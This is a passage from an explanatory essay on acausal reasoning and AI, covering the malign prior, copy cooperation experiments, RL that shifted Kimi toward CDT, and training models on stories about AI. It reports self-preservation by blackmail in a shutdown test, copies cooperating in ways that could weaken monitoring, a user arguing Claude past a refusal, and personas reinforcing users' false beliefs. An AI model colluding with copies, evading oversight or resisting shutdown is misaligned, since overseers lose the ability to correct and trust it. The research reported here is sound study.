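Wyeth was persuaded because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior doesn't especially favor data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of a star. It is therefore surprising that the data come from a decision-maker, and a program that explains this gains weight. In Wyeth's terms, the person who uses the predictor lives in Predictoria, and the manipulators live in Adversaria. The manipulators simulate only decision-makers, so the hypothesis that they produce the data explains why the data come from one.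 We don't need this explanation, because we already know that any predictor in our universe has to be part of it.

Wyeth compares the argument to one for the existence of God. You might think it unlikely that you would be a conscious being rather than a rock unless a conscious creator had wanted you to exist. In Wyeth's view, Solomonoff induction gives such reasoning more weight than we should, because it starts from a mistaken assumption about its own situation.

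Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. It would require Adversaria to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of spare computing power. Adversaria's inhabitants must care very much about other universes, which Wyeth thinks may be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rivals they can't fully model. Predictoria's universe should preferably be simple too, because otherwise Adversaria's inhabitants would need to run many more simulations to include it.

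Waiting to intervene also weakens Adversaria's influence. Suppose a hypothesis assigns a 50 per cent chance to an intervention at each important moment. After ten such moments without one, its weight relative to the honest hypothesis has fallen by a factor of 1,024. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, had argued that the manipulators could avoid this by stopping each simulation after its intervention and starting a new one from a later point in Predictoria's history. Wyeth replies that the program must then also specify the moment of intervention, which takes extra bits. Short descriptions can specify only a limited number of moments, so Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene, though this might take many years. Wyeth's best guess is that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

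### Where the manipulators would have to be

The malign prior argument doesn't need a second physical universe. Solomonoff induction runs every program, including the one that contains the manipulators, so they would exist at least as part of the predictor's calculation, just as the hostile creatures exist in the Monte Carlo predictor's simulations. The calculation takes place in our world and affects the output through ordinary causation. Even if a real Adversaria with the same physics and history existed somewhere, destroying it would not change the prediction.

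If the inhabitants of a real Adversaria follow FDT, they may regard themselves as also choosing for the copy inside the predictor, much as you choose for your twin. That could give them a reason to go ahead with the plan. But for the person who relies on the prediction, what matters is which programs the predictor runs and how much weight it gives them.

Matolcsi's oracle is different because it doesn't have to run the simulators. It gives the same advice whether or not they exist, as long as it believes in them. If it were in one of their simulations, they would control its data, but their influence would be ordinary causation within a larger world. People in our world would follow the bad advice only if the oracle were not in a simulation, and in that case its belief in the simulators is enough to produce the advice.

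### Do trained networks resemble the ideal predictor?

A language model does a limited amount of computing to predict each token, so it can't simulate billions of years of a universe's history along the way. Training adjusts one network's weights a little at a time to improve its predictions of the training text, and doesn't compare every possible program. The literal version of the malign prior argument therefore describes current models poorly.

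Limiting the ideal predictor's running time may not make it safe, as some people hoped. A version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time still has a guarantee that its total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any good program it considers by no more than roughly that program's length. But critics in the discussion of Wyeth's post pointed out that a time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too long. The program given the most weight would have to use shortcuts, and might be another general predictor with goals of its own.

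The guarantee doesn't rule out a few harmful mistakes. Suppose the best honest program is 1,000 bits long. Giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows around 100 such errors. A program with its own goals could make them on the decisions that matter most, even if nobody in another universe were involved.

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano raises a related concern about neural networks. Training implicitly favours some explanations of the data over others, and he thinks it favours the wrong ones, so networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways that people don't endorse. He considers this a problem for alignment as well as performance. This concern is more practical than the malign prior, because a network can generalise badly without containing any agents.

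The belief-based version of the argument applies more easily to language models. A model could learn about simulations and the malign prior from its training data and then reason as Matolcsi's oracle does. Hubinger and colleagues think the danger depends on how a model represents the "cameras" it is predicting. If it predicts what a particular physical process of writing and data collection will produce, simulated cameras elsewhere are irrelevant. If it treats any source that fits its data as possible, it may give some weight to a source that simulators control, and predict that they will suddenly change the world.

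An improbable prompt makes this worse. For example, if the prompt reports a very lucky result from a random number generator, the model may assign a higher probability to someone having arranged it. The probability that the model is in a simulation therefore sets another floor on how unlikely a prompt can safely be. Training on older text doesn't lower this floor, and adding details to the prompt doesn't help much because simulators could fake those too.

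Training might produce a model that ignores simulations, because thinking about them doesn't help it predict ordinary text. But if training produces a very general search for explanations, the search will include simulations too. Hubinger and colleagues don't think prompts or basic training methods can settle which of these a model has learned. Researchers would probably have to look inside the network to find out.

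## Do copies of a language model reason acausally about each other?

Copies of a language model are the closest thing to exact twins that researchers can experiment on. They have the same weights, a developer can give them the same prompt, and both are known to exist. Both run on computers in our world, so this case of acausal reasoning doesn't involve other worlds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without any contact. It adds that this could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another, but might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with the models.

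### What one copy's choice reveals about another's

Two runs of one model correlate because they have a common cause in the weights and the prompt. The weights, prompt and sampling settings give the model some probability $p$ of cooperating, and each copy's choice is then an independent draw, like the separate drafts of Billy's story. An observer who knows $p$ learns nothing about one copy by watching the other. But a copy that doesn't know $p$ can treat its own choice as evidence about $p$, and so about the other copy.

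Suppose two copies play the twins' game, in which each can give up one dollar so that the other gets two. If a copy knows that $p$ is 0.5, it expects the other to cooperate half the time whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth nothing on average and defecting is worth one dollar, so EDT recommends defecting. EDT recommends the same for any other known value of $p$, because cooperating is worth $2p-1$ dollars and defecting is worth $2p$.

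Now suppose the copy thinks that $p$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95. It expects copies of itself to agree most of the time, but doesn't know on what. If it cooperates, there is a 95 per cent chance that $p$ is 0.95, so the chance that the other copy cooperates too is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

If it defects, the chance that the other copy cooperates is only 0.095. The expected payoff is $2(0.905) - 1 = 0.81$ dollars for cooperating and $2(0.095) = 0.19$ dollars for defecting, so cooperating is the better choice under EDT.

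A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, gives a general rule for such cases. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that the other copy cooperates if this one does and if it doesn't. Let $m$ be the average value that the copy expects $p$ to have. Then

$$a - b = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}$$

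The top of the fraction is the variance of $p$, which measures how widely the copy's guesses about $p$ are spread. The bottom is the variance of a single choice. In this game $a - b$ must exceed one half, so EDT recommends cooperating only if uncertainty about $p$ accounts for more than half of the uncertainty about what the copy will do. The table compares four beliefs that each have an average of 0.5.

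| What the copy believes about $p$ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.33 | 0.67 | Defect |
| It is 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Cooperate |
| It is 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |

Self-knowledge can therefore remove an EDT agent's reason to cooperate, much as it does in the tickle defence. A model that ran thousands of trials on its own weights would know $p$ almost exactly and, under EDT, would defect. Such a probability is hard to find by introspection. The research note gives the example of trying to estimate how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who has run the trials may see no correlation between two copies, even though each copy has good reason to see one.

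This need not happen to an FDT agent. If both copies cooperate with probability $p$, each gets $p$ dollars on average. So an FDT agent who regards $p$ as the output of the procedure she shares with her copy would set it to 1, regardless of the results of earlier trials.

If the program always takes the most likely token, two copies with the same prompt should give the same answer, as in the last row of the table. With ordinary sampling, a difference in one early word can lead them to different conclusions. Deployed copies also rarely have the same prompt. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that an exact copy would need the same base model, instructions and surrounding software, which is rare in practice.

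### What models answer when asked

The main test of models' views on decision theory is DTBench, a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published in 2024. Some questions test whether a model understands the theories, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in a given situation. Another 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, mostly by having it choose in cases where CDT and EDT disagree. Models that understood decision theory better tended to favour EDT.

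Anthropic repeated the test on its own recent models and found the same pattern. Models also showed more understanding and agreed more with EDT when they did more computing before answering. The correlation between understanding and rejecting CDT varies between developers. It is about 0.97 across Anthropic's models and about 0.55 across OpenAI's. If greater ability were enough to lead a model away from CDT, one would expect these correlations to be closer.

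DTBench doesn't score agreement with FDT, which gives the same answer as EDT to most of the benchmark's questions. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in ten. So the model may favour FDT, and agree with EDT only because the two theories usually give the same answer.

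One of those answers concerned a blackmail letter like the termite letter, but about a scandal. Mythos 5 advised against paying, as FDT and CDT do. But it recognised the problem, named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper it came from, and noted the expected answer. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may explain part of the result.

FDT fits an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, less well. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so a preference for FDT can't explain the disagreement. Cooper had already set aside 16 questions that measure other things besides a preference between theories. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that the program it is checking will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus said no all four times.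 The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

An informal survey from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, put Newcomb's problem to seven models. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) All four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and all three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) took one box. Professional philosophers are much more divided, and more of them take both boxes than take one.

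The survey then asked the models whether they would change their answers if the opaque box held 1,001 dollars instead of a million. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and calculated that taking one box would yield about 991 dollars on average and taking both about 1,010. Grok got the same figures but still took one box. Claude also kept to one box, but wrote that its original answer had been appealing partly because of the size of the prize.

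The writer took the switch as a sign that a model had been following expected values instead of a principle, but EDT is itself a rule about expected values. With these prizes, taking one box is worth more only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT recommends switching, as DeepSeek did, and Grok's refusal is harder to justify. The original prompt only named the problem, so each model could assume a different accuracy.

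The survey also included the smoking lesion. Qwen refused to give a "personal" answer, and the other six chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its choice. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, although an EDT agent who accepts the tickle defence might smoke too. The writer asked each question only a few times, and the models' stated confidence changed with small changes in wording. The models may also have learned their answers from people who write about decision theory online, many of whom take one box.

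### What models do when told that the other player is similar

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their opinions. They gave nine models the twins' game with one point added to every payoff, so that each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model chose ten times at each level of similarity.

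When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They reached full cooperation at between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity approached 100 per cent.

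In one run at 100 per cent, Haiku reasoned that defection was the dominant option, that an identical player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. Both models used the similarity to predict the other player but not as a reason to choose differently, and Lewis would have agreed with them.

The models also interpreted the percentage in different ways. Suppose the similarity is $s$. On one interpretation, the other player does what you do with probability $s$ and otherwise defects. Cooperating is worth $2s$ and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate above 50 per cent. On the second interpretation, the other player does the opposite of what you do whenever it doesn't match you. Cooperating is still worth $2s$, but defecting is worth $s + 3(1-s)$, so the threshold rises to 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, Haiku sometimes made the second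 calculation, got 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated.

The models responded to payoffs much as this kind of reasoning predicts. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefits of cooperation so that the threshold on the first interpretation fell to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating almost always at somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. Gemini's switch to cooperation was also sharper when it reasoned more. Cooperation was much rarer with three players. If each of the other two has an independent 50 per cent chance of following you, the chance that both do is only 25 per cent.

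According to another AI model that classified the arguments in their reasoning, the models nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely the players' combined payoff, so they didn't seem to cooperate out of kindness. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning.

Many current models therefore reason about a similar player as Hofstadter recommended, but they often do so without good evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how anyone makes decisions. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. The prompt's wording also affected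 cooperation. When it gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude always defected.

### Can a model predict a different model?

A model that faces its own copy can reason that the copy will probably choose as it does. With a different model, it also needs to know whether that model reasons the same way. Chan raised this problem in a comment on another researcher's post, whose main example was GPT-5. Chan thought the post's results showed an inclination towards superrationality, which seems to stop some recent models from defecting against identical copies. But a model that merely assumes others reason as it does can be exploited, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness.

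Kundu and colleagues' results show how that could happen. They had five models answer questions on moral dilemmas, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge, and gave each pair of models similarity scores based mostly on how often their answers matched. The models then played each other with these scores in their prompts. The average payoff would be 1 point if every model defected and 2 if every model cooperated. It was 1.73 when the scores came from the moral questions and 1.02 when they came from the expert knowledge test, where the models' answers often differed.

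In another version, each model read the other's answers and explanations, then judged for itself how similar the two were. On the expert knowledge test, the models rated themselves as much more similar than their answers were, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. The scores also depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged, which makes them weak as predictions about the other player.

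More cooperation benefits the players as a group, but a model that misjudges how similar the other player is can lose points by cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every similarity score, so a model that relies on a high score and cooperates gets nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3 points.

### Training Kimi to defect against its copies

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the six that cooperated when the stated similarity was high. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward Kimi for doing well against its own copies. In reinforcement learning, developers sample answers from a model, score them, and adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely.

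The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each a short story in which Kimi plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself with the same prompt. In one story, two market stallholders sell the same goods and must each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. The payoffs matched those in the twins' game, except that some prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. None of the stories contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem.

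Before training had much effect, Kimi reasoned at length about the stall problem. It noted that slashing is dominant, but decided to hold because it reasoned that an identical instance would reach the same conclusion. It briefly considered that different random numbers might make the two instances choose differently, but dismissed this possibility because the prompt stressed that they had the same weights. Sampling does let instances with the same weights choose differently, and training made use of those differences.

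At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored every answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then subtracted the group's average score. The training made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

To see why this rewards defection, suppose a fraction $p$ of a large group cooperates. With the twins' payoffs, a cooperator's average score is then $2p-1$ and a defector's is $2p$, as before. The average score of the whole group is

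$$p(2p-1) + (1-p)(2p) = p$$

Relative to the group, the scores are therefore

$$\text{cooperator: } (2p-1) - p = p-1, \qquad \text{defector: } 2p - p = p$$

If 90 per cent of the group cooperates, a cooperator gets −0.1 and a defector gets 0.9. If everyone does the same thing, everyone gets zero. In any mixed group, cooperators score below the group's average and defectors score above it, so training makes cooperation less likely.

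The rule compares answers from the same weights to the same prompt, so every answer in a group had the same $p$. One answer's choice is therefore no evidence about the others', as in the case where a copy knows its own $p$. In effect, the training compares cooperating with defecting while holding the rest of the group fixed, and defecting always does better. A CDT agent compares her options in the same way. The researchers cite a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, in settings like this, a broad class of reinforcement learners can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT.

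The group's average score is $p$, so it falls as cooperation becomes rarer. One reader compared this to brain damage, since a model that is learning should score higher. Others replied that the trained model would do better than the original against the same opponent. If the two played each other, the trained model would defect and get 2 points, while the original would cooperate and lose 1. Standard reinforcement learning treats a model's opponents as fixed and improves the model against them, even when the opponents are copies of the model that are improving at the same time.

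A different rule could have the opposite effect. If both players received their combined payoff, two cooperators would each score 2, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0, so cooperation would do best. Developers could also make small random changes to the weights, let each variant play only its own copies, and keep the highest-scoring variants. A variant that cooperates 60 per cent of the time would average 0.6 points and one that cooperates 40 per cent of the time 0.4, so selection would favour cooperation. A choice to cooperate would then be evidence of a more cooperative variant, because $p$ differs between variants.

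### Did Kimi's opinions change too?

The researchers trained Kimi until its behaviour settled, which took 70 steps. They then asked it to name the correct decision theory. In 1,000 samples, it answered CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Its other answers were mostly FDT or UDT, not EDT. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered FDT 100 times out of 100.

On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Such a lopsided result would very rarely happen by chance. The change went beyond the kind of problem used in training. Only three of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three involved a stag hunt (a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the larger animal), and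 three were abstract.

The training did not make Kimi's views consistent. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to conclude that cooperating is rational.

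The researchers ran this experiment on one model and designed it to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on problems so similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Training with many agents in more realistic settings could have a similar effect, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, and later training might easily reverse the effect. But developers could also do far more than 70 steps of such training in total, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

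### From opinions to conduct

A model's stated preference for FDT is better evidence of how it answers questions about decision theory than of what it would do if it met a copy of itself at work. One reader of the Kimi experiment suggested that models tell users what they think the users want to hear, since few people bring up FDT unless they like it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered didn't mention FDT. But a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. In one LessWrong user's test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but took one box when the prompt told it to disregard the consensus among philosophers.

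In the Kimi experiment, the researchers rewarded only the model's choices, but its opinions changed as well, so the two can be connected. This doesn't show that changing a model's opinions would change its choices, or that a model with strong opinions will act on them when a task doesn't look like a philosophy problem.

Models that reason more don't always cooperate more, even though reasoning is associated with stated support for EDT. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of models in a public goods game, in which everyone shares the returns on contributions equally. Traditional models kept cooperating, while reasoning models often contributed less or became inconsistent. This wasn't a test of acausal reasoning, because the players met repeatedly and could respond to each other's behaviour. It does show that a model's stated preference for cooperative theories is a poor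 guide to how it behaves in groups.

More capable models have tended to move away from CDT, which is puzzling if reinforcement learning favours it. One reader thought the main possibilities were that developers' actual training doesn't reward CDT behaviour, or that it does but the models' stated views don't reflect this. A researcher who helped develop DTBench thought developers probably don't do much of the relevant training yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no decision-theory evaluation that could show whether the trend has continued.

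Developers also have commercial reasons to want copies that work well together, and may reward them as a team. Some readers expect this to push models towards EDT or FDT, the reverse of what happened to Kimi. Others think a model could instead learn to do whatever its developer would want. It would then cooperate with its copies because this helps the company, but would have no reason to plant trees for a distant civilisation.

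## When a model's text shapes later models, is the link causal?

Copies of one model give similar answers because they share weights. An older model can influence a newer one more directly, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. This influence runs from earlier to later within our own world, though some people describe it as prophecy, or as a future machine bringing about its own existence.

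Let $y_1$ be a text by an older model, $D_2$ the training data of a newer one, $\theta_2$ the newer model's weights and $y_2$ the text it produces. The path is

$$y_1 \to D_2 \to \theta_2 \to y_2$$

People often help with the first step by posting the text, quoting it or replying to it. A user can also bypass training by pasting the text into the newer model's prompt. The link through training passes the intervention test that the two sealed calculators failed, because changing the older model's text before anyone collects it also changes the newer model's weights.

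*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) demonstrates on a small scale how one model's text can change a later model's behavior through training. The researchers started with a version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained further on unpopular aesthetic preferences. That training had made it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. They asked this model to describe itself, then trained the original GPT-4.1 on its answers. The newly trained model misbehaved slightly more often than the one that had written the answers. Training on self-descriptions by the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

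### Stories that make themselves true

The philosopher Nick Land helped found the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at Warwick University in the 1990s that developed the idea of "hyperstition". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) quotes his explanation that hyperstitions, unlike superstitions, "function causally to bring about their own reality". His example is economic confidence, which can produce the growth people expect. A model asked for a document from 2050 can at best produce a forecast, whereas a hyperstition is supposed to make the forecast come true.

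The Warwick group also called hyperstition a "time-traveling device" and a "Call to the Old Ones", a reference to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. A story about the future can affect that future without time travel, because people may read the story beforehand and act on it.

A cryptocurrency provides an example. Someone set up conversations between pairs of Claude models, and material from these went into training another AI agent, Terminal of Truths. On X, the agent proposed a mythical creature called Goatseus Maximus and said it would keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". An anonymous user created a coin with that name, the agent endorsed it, and investors pushed its total value above 500 million dollars in little more than a week. At each step, somebody read a post and acted on it. The prophecy was also easy to fulfil, because the price of such a coin depends mostly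 on what people think of it.

### How a chatbot comes to talk like a prophet

Shanahan and Singler studied two long conversations that Shanahan had with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first began with a whispered request for a story about the model's situation and a promise that nobody else would see it. Claude wrote about an AI called Charlie that hides its true self from a watchful company. After that, Claude was willing to discuss its own supposed consciousness. In the second, Shanahan had Claude act as an imaginary computer with godlike powers, then asked it to become Maitreya, the future Buddha.

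Claude followed Shanahan's lead closely, even whispering when he whispered and stopping when he stopped. Shanahan introduced Buddhism and hyperstition, and repeatedly urged Claude to be more adventurous. Singler, who has done fieldwork among new religious movements, traced the resulting vocabulary to sacred texts, New Age writing, science fiction and online speculation about superintelligence. Much of it was quoted or remixed, and Claude misquoted a Buddhist sutra and a ritual by the occultist Aleister Crowley. The prompts and the training data therefore explain much of why a chatbot might speak of awakening or destiny.

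At one point, Claude refused to go on, partly out of concern for people it might talk to afterwards. Shanahan answered that this instance of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended, so there would be no downstream consequences, and Claude continued. The model's weights didn't change as it talked, but Shanahan and Singler later put both transcripts online, where developers could collect them for training.

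Some people in the communities that Shanahan and Singler describe would like to publish fiction about kind and trustworthy AI so that future models learn from it. Others post text by much darker characters. One possible reason is that they believe a model that knows only benevolent characters will be less capable, or may switch to the opposite role.

### What happens when models train on stories about AI

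In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

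The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The first set of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered situations like those in it. The second set came from a textbook and described situations that the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

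| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

So what people write about AI can affect how a model expects an AI to behave. But the bad stories had the weakest effect, and that effect disappeared on the textbook questions. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the loss of bad stories may not be the only cause of the improvement in the second row.

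Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good-AI documents chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model that had read bad-AI documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, in which case a story about a treacherous AI could make a model slightly safer.

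In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar test on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same good-AI or bad-AI documents and then trained it to reason, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document mostly led to similar behaviour, and both versions did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing attention to alignment, whether they showed good or bad AI.

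Anthropic got better results by training models on stories about admirable AI characters and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in a fictional scenario where an AI can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an affair. The training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

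The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. One possible reason is that Anthropic's texts explained the characters' reasons and inner lives at length. But fiction may not be the best format. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on a related project, describes training a model on half a billion tokens of stories about angelic beings and then telling it that it was one. The results were mildly positive, but the writer became more pessimistic about fiction and now expects simple, repetitive messages to work better.

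Training documents can also change how learning one behaviour affects a model's other behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misbehaviour.

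### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

When Anthropic announced its results on X, it claimed more than its experiments had shown. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believed that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The research post is more tentative and says that Claude "most likely" learned such expectations from science fiction.

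*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on LessWrong, objects that most of the research has little to do with this explanation. The most efficient remedy was training Claude on conversations in which it gives users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. A commenter answered that the best remedy for a problem may have little to do with its cause. On this view, the experiment with positive stories is relevant to the cause because it shows that expectations from early training still affect how the finished assistant behaves.

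The post's writer replied that at least two other explanations fit the same data. Claude may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers, such as an employee facing dismissal, especially because the scenario was full of details that made sense only if someone was going to use them. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many positive stories could have outweighed the original cause.

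Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence against the second alternative, since further reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks reduced the misbehaviour. They also found that Claude behaved worse in a related scenario when the prompt gave the AI a different name. This suggests that safety training had taught the model to behave well as Claude, and that under other names it fell back on what it had learned earlier. But it could have learned that earlier behaviour as easily from stories about people as from stories about machines.

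A direct test would remove evil-AI stories from one model's training data and stories of human blackmail from another's, then compare the two models. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest, but it used a small model and multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the evidence for a general influence of early training is good, but the evidence that evil-AI stories in particular caused the blackmail is weak.

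The critic also thinks the issue matters less for very capable systems, which could work out for themselves that power is useful for almost any goal. The critic argues that if stories do make models dangerous, the company that trains on those stories is responsible, not novelists or researchers who warn about AI. One of the post's opponents agreed that developers should filter the data in that case.

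### The spiral personas

The most striking examples of text addressed to future models come from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit and other online accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The resulting characters had a lot in common, including an obsession with spirals and recursion, so Lopez called them spiral personas. Most of the cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

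In a typical case, the supposed awakening happened in April 2025, and the user began posting on the persona's behalf in May. By about June, the two had started a project. Some pairs shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that described one persona in enough detail to restore it elsewhere. Many published long manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting these ideas into the training data of the next generation of models.

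All of this text spreads by ordinary means. A seed can work as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot, and about half of those Lopez tried on ChatGPT 5 produced a persona of the right sort. A manifesto can affect a later model only after a developer collects it and trains on it. Lopez doesn't show that any later model picked up the ideas in this way. The manifestos also can't explain the surge of cases at the start of April, because they generally appeared after it. Lopez mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March.

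Lopez sees the persona as the agent, and compares most of these relationships to parasitism because the personas reinforce their users' false beliefs. *Persona Parasitology* argues that what spreads is a pattern of ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that harms people. The pattern could also reach future models without anyone intending it. If personas lead people to post a lot of text and developers collect it, the most prolific patterns will be overrepresented in the training data.

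This account predicts that a pattern will do less harm if it spreads through a long private relationship, since it then depends on the user staying well enough to keep talking. A pattern that spreads through training data can do more harm, because the user only has to upload the text once. *Persona Parasitology* therefore predicted that different strains would appear within about a year. If the personas still look alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, according to the paper.

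A commenter offered a simpler explanation. Vaguely spiritual writing is common in training data, and some people find it extremely engaging. A model that developers reward for engagement or approval could learn to produce more of it for receptive users. This would explain how one update could have such a sudden effect, without a parasite or a persona with plans. The explanations are partly compatible, because a habit that begins with rewards for engagement could later spread through seeds. Lopez's evidence isn't enough to tell them apart, because it comes from what users chose to post and not from an experiment.

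### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" has an exact meaning when the prophecy is a probability. Suppose an AI model announces a probability $p$ that a new game will become a hit. People are more likely to buy a game that they expect to succeed, so the announcement changes the true probability to

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

If the model announces 90 per cent, the true chance is 82 per cent, and if it announces 20 per cent, the true chance is 26 per cent. An announced forecast $p$ is correct only if $p = 0.1 + 0.8p$, so the only correct forecast is the fixed point, $p = 0.5$.

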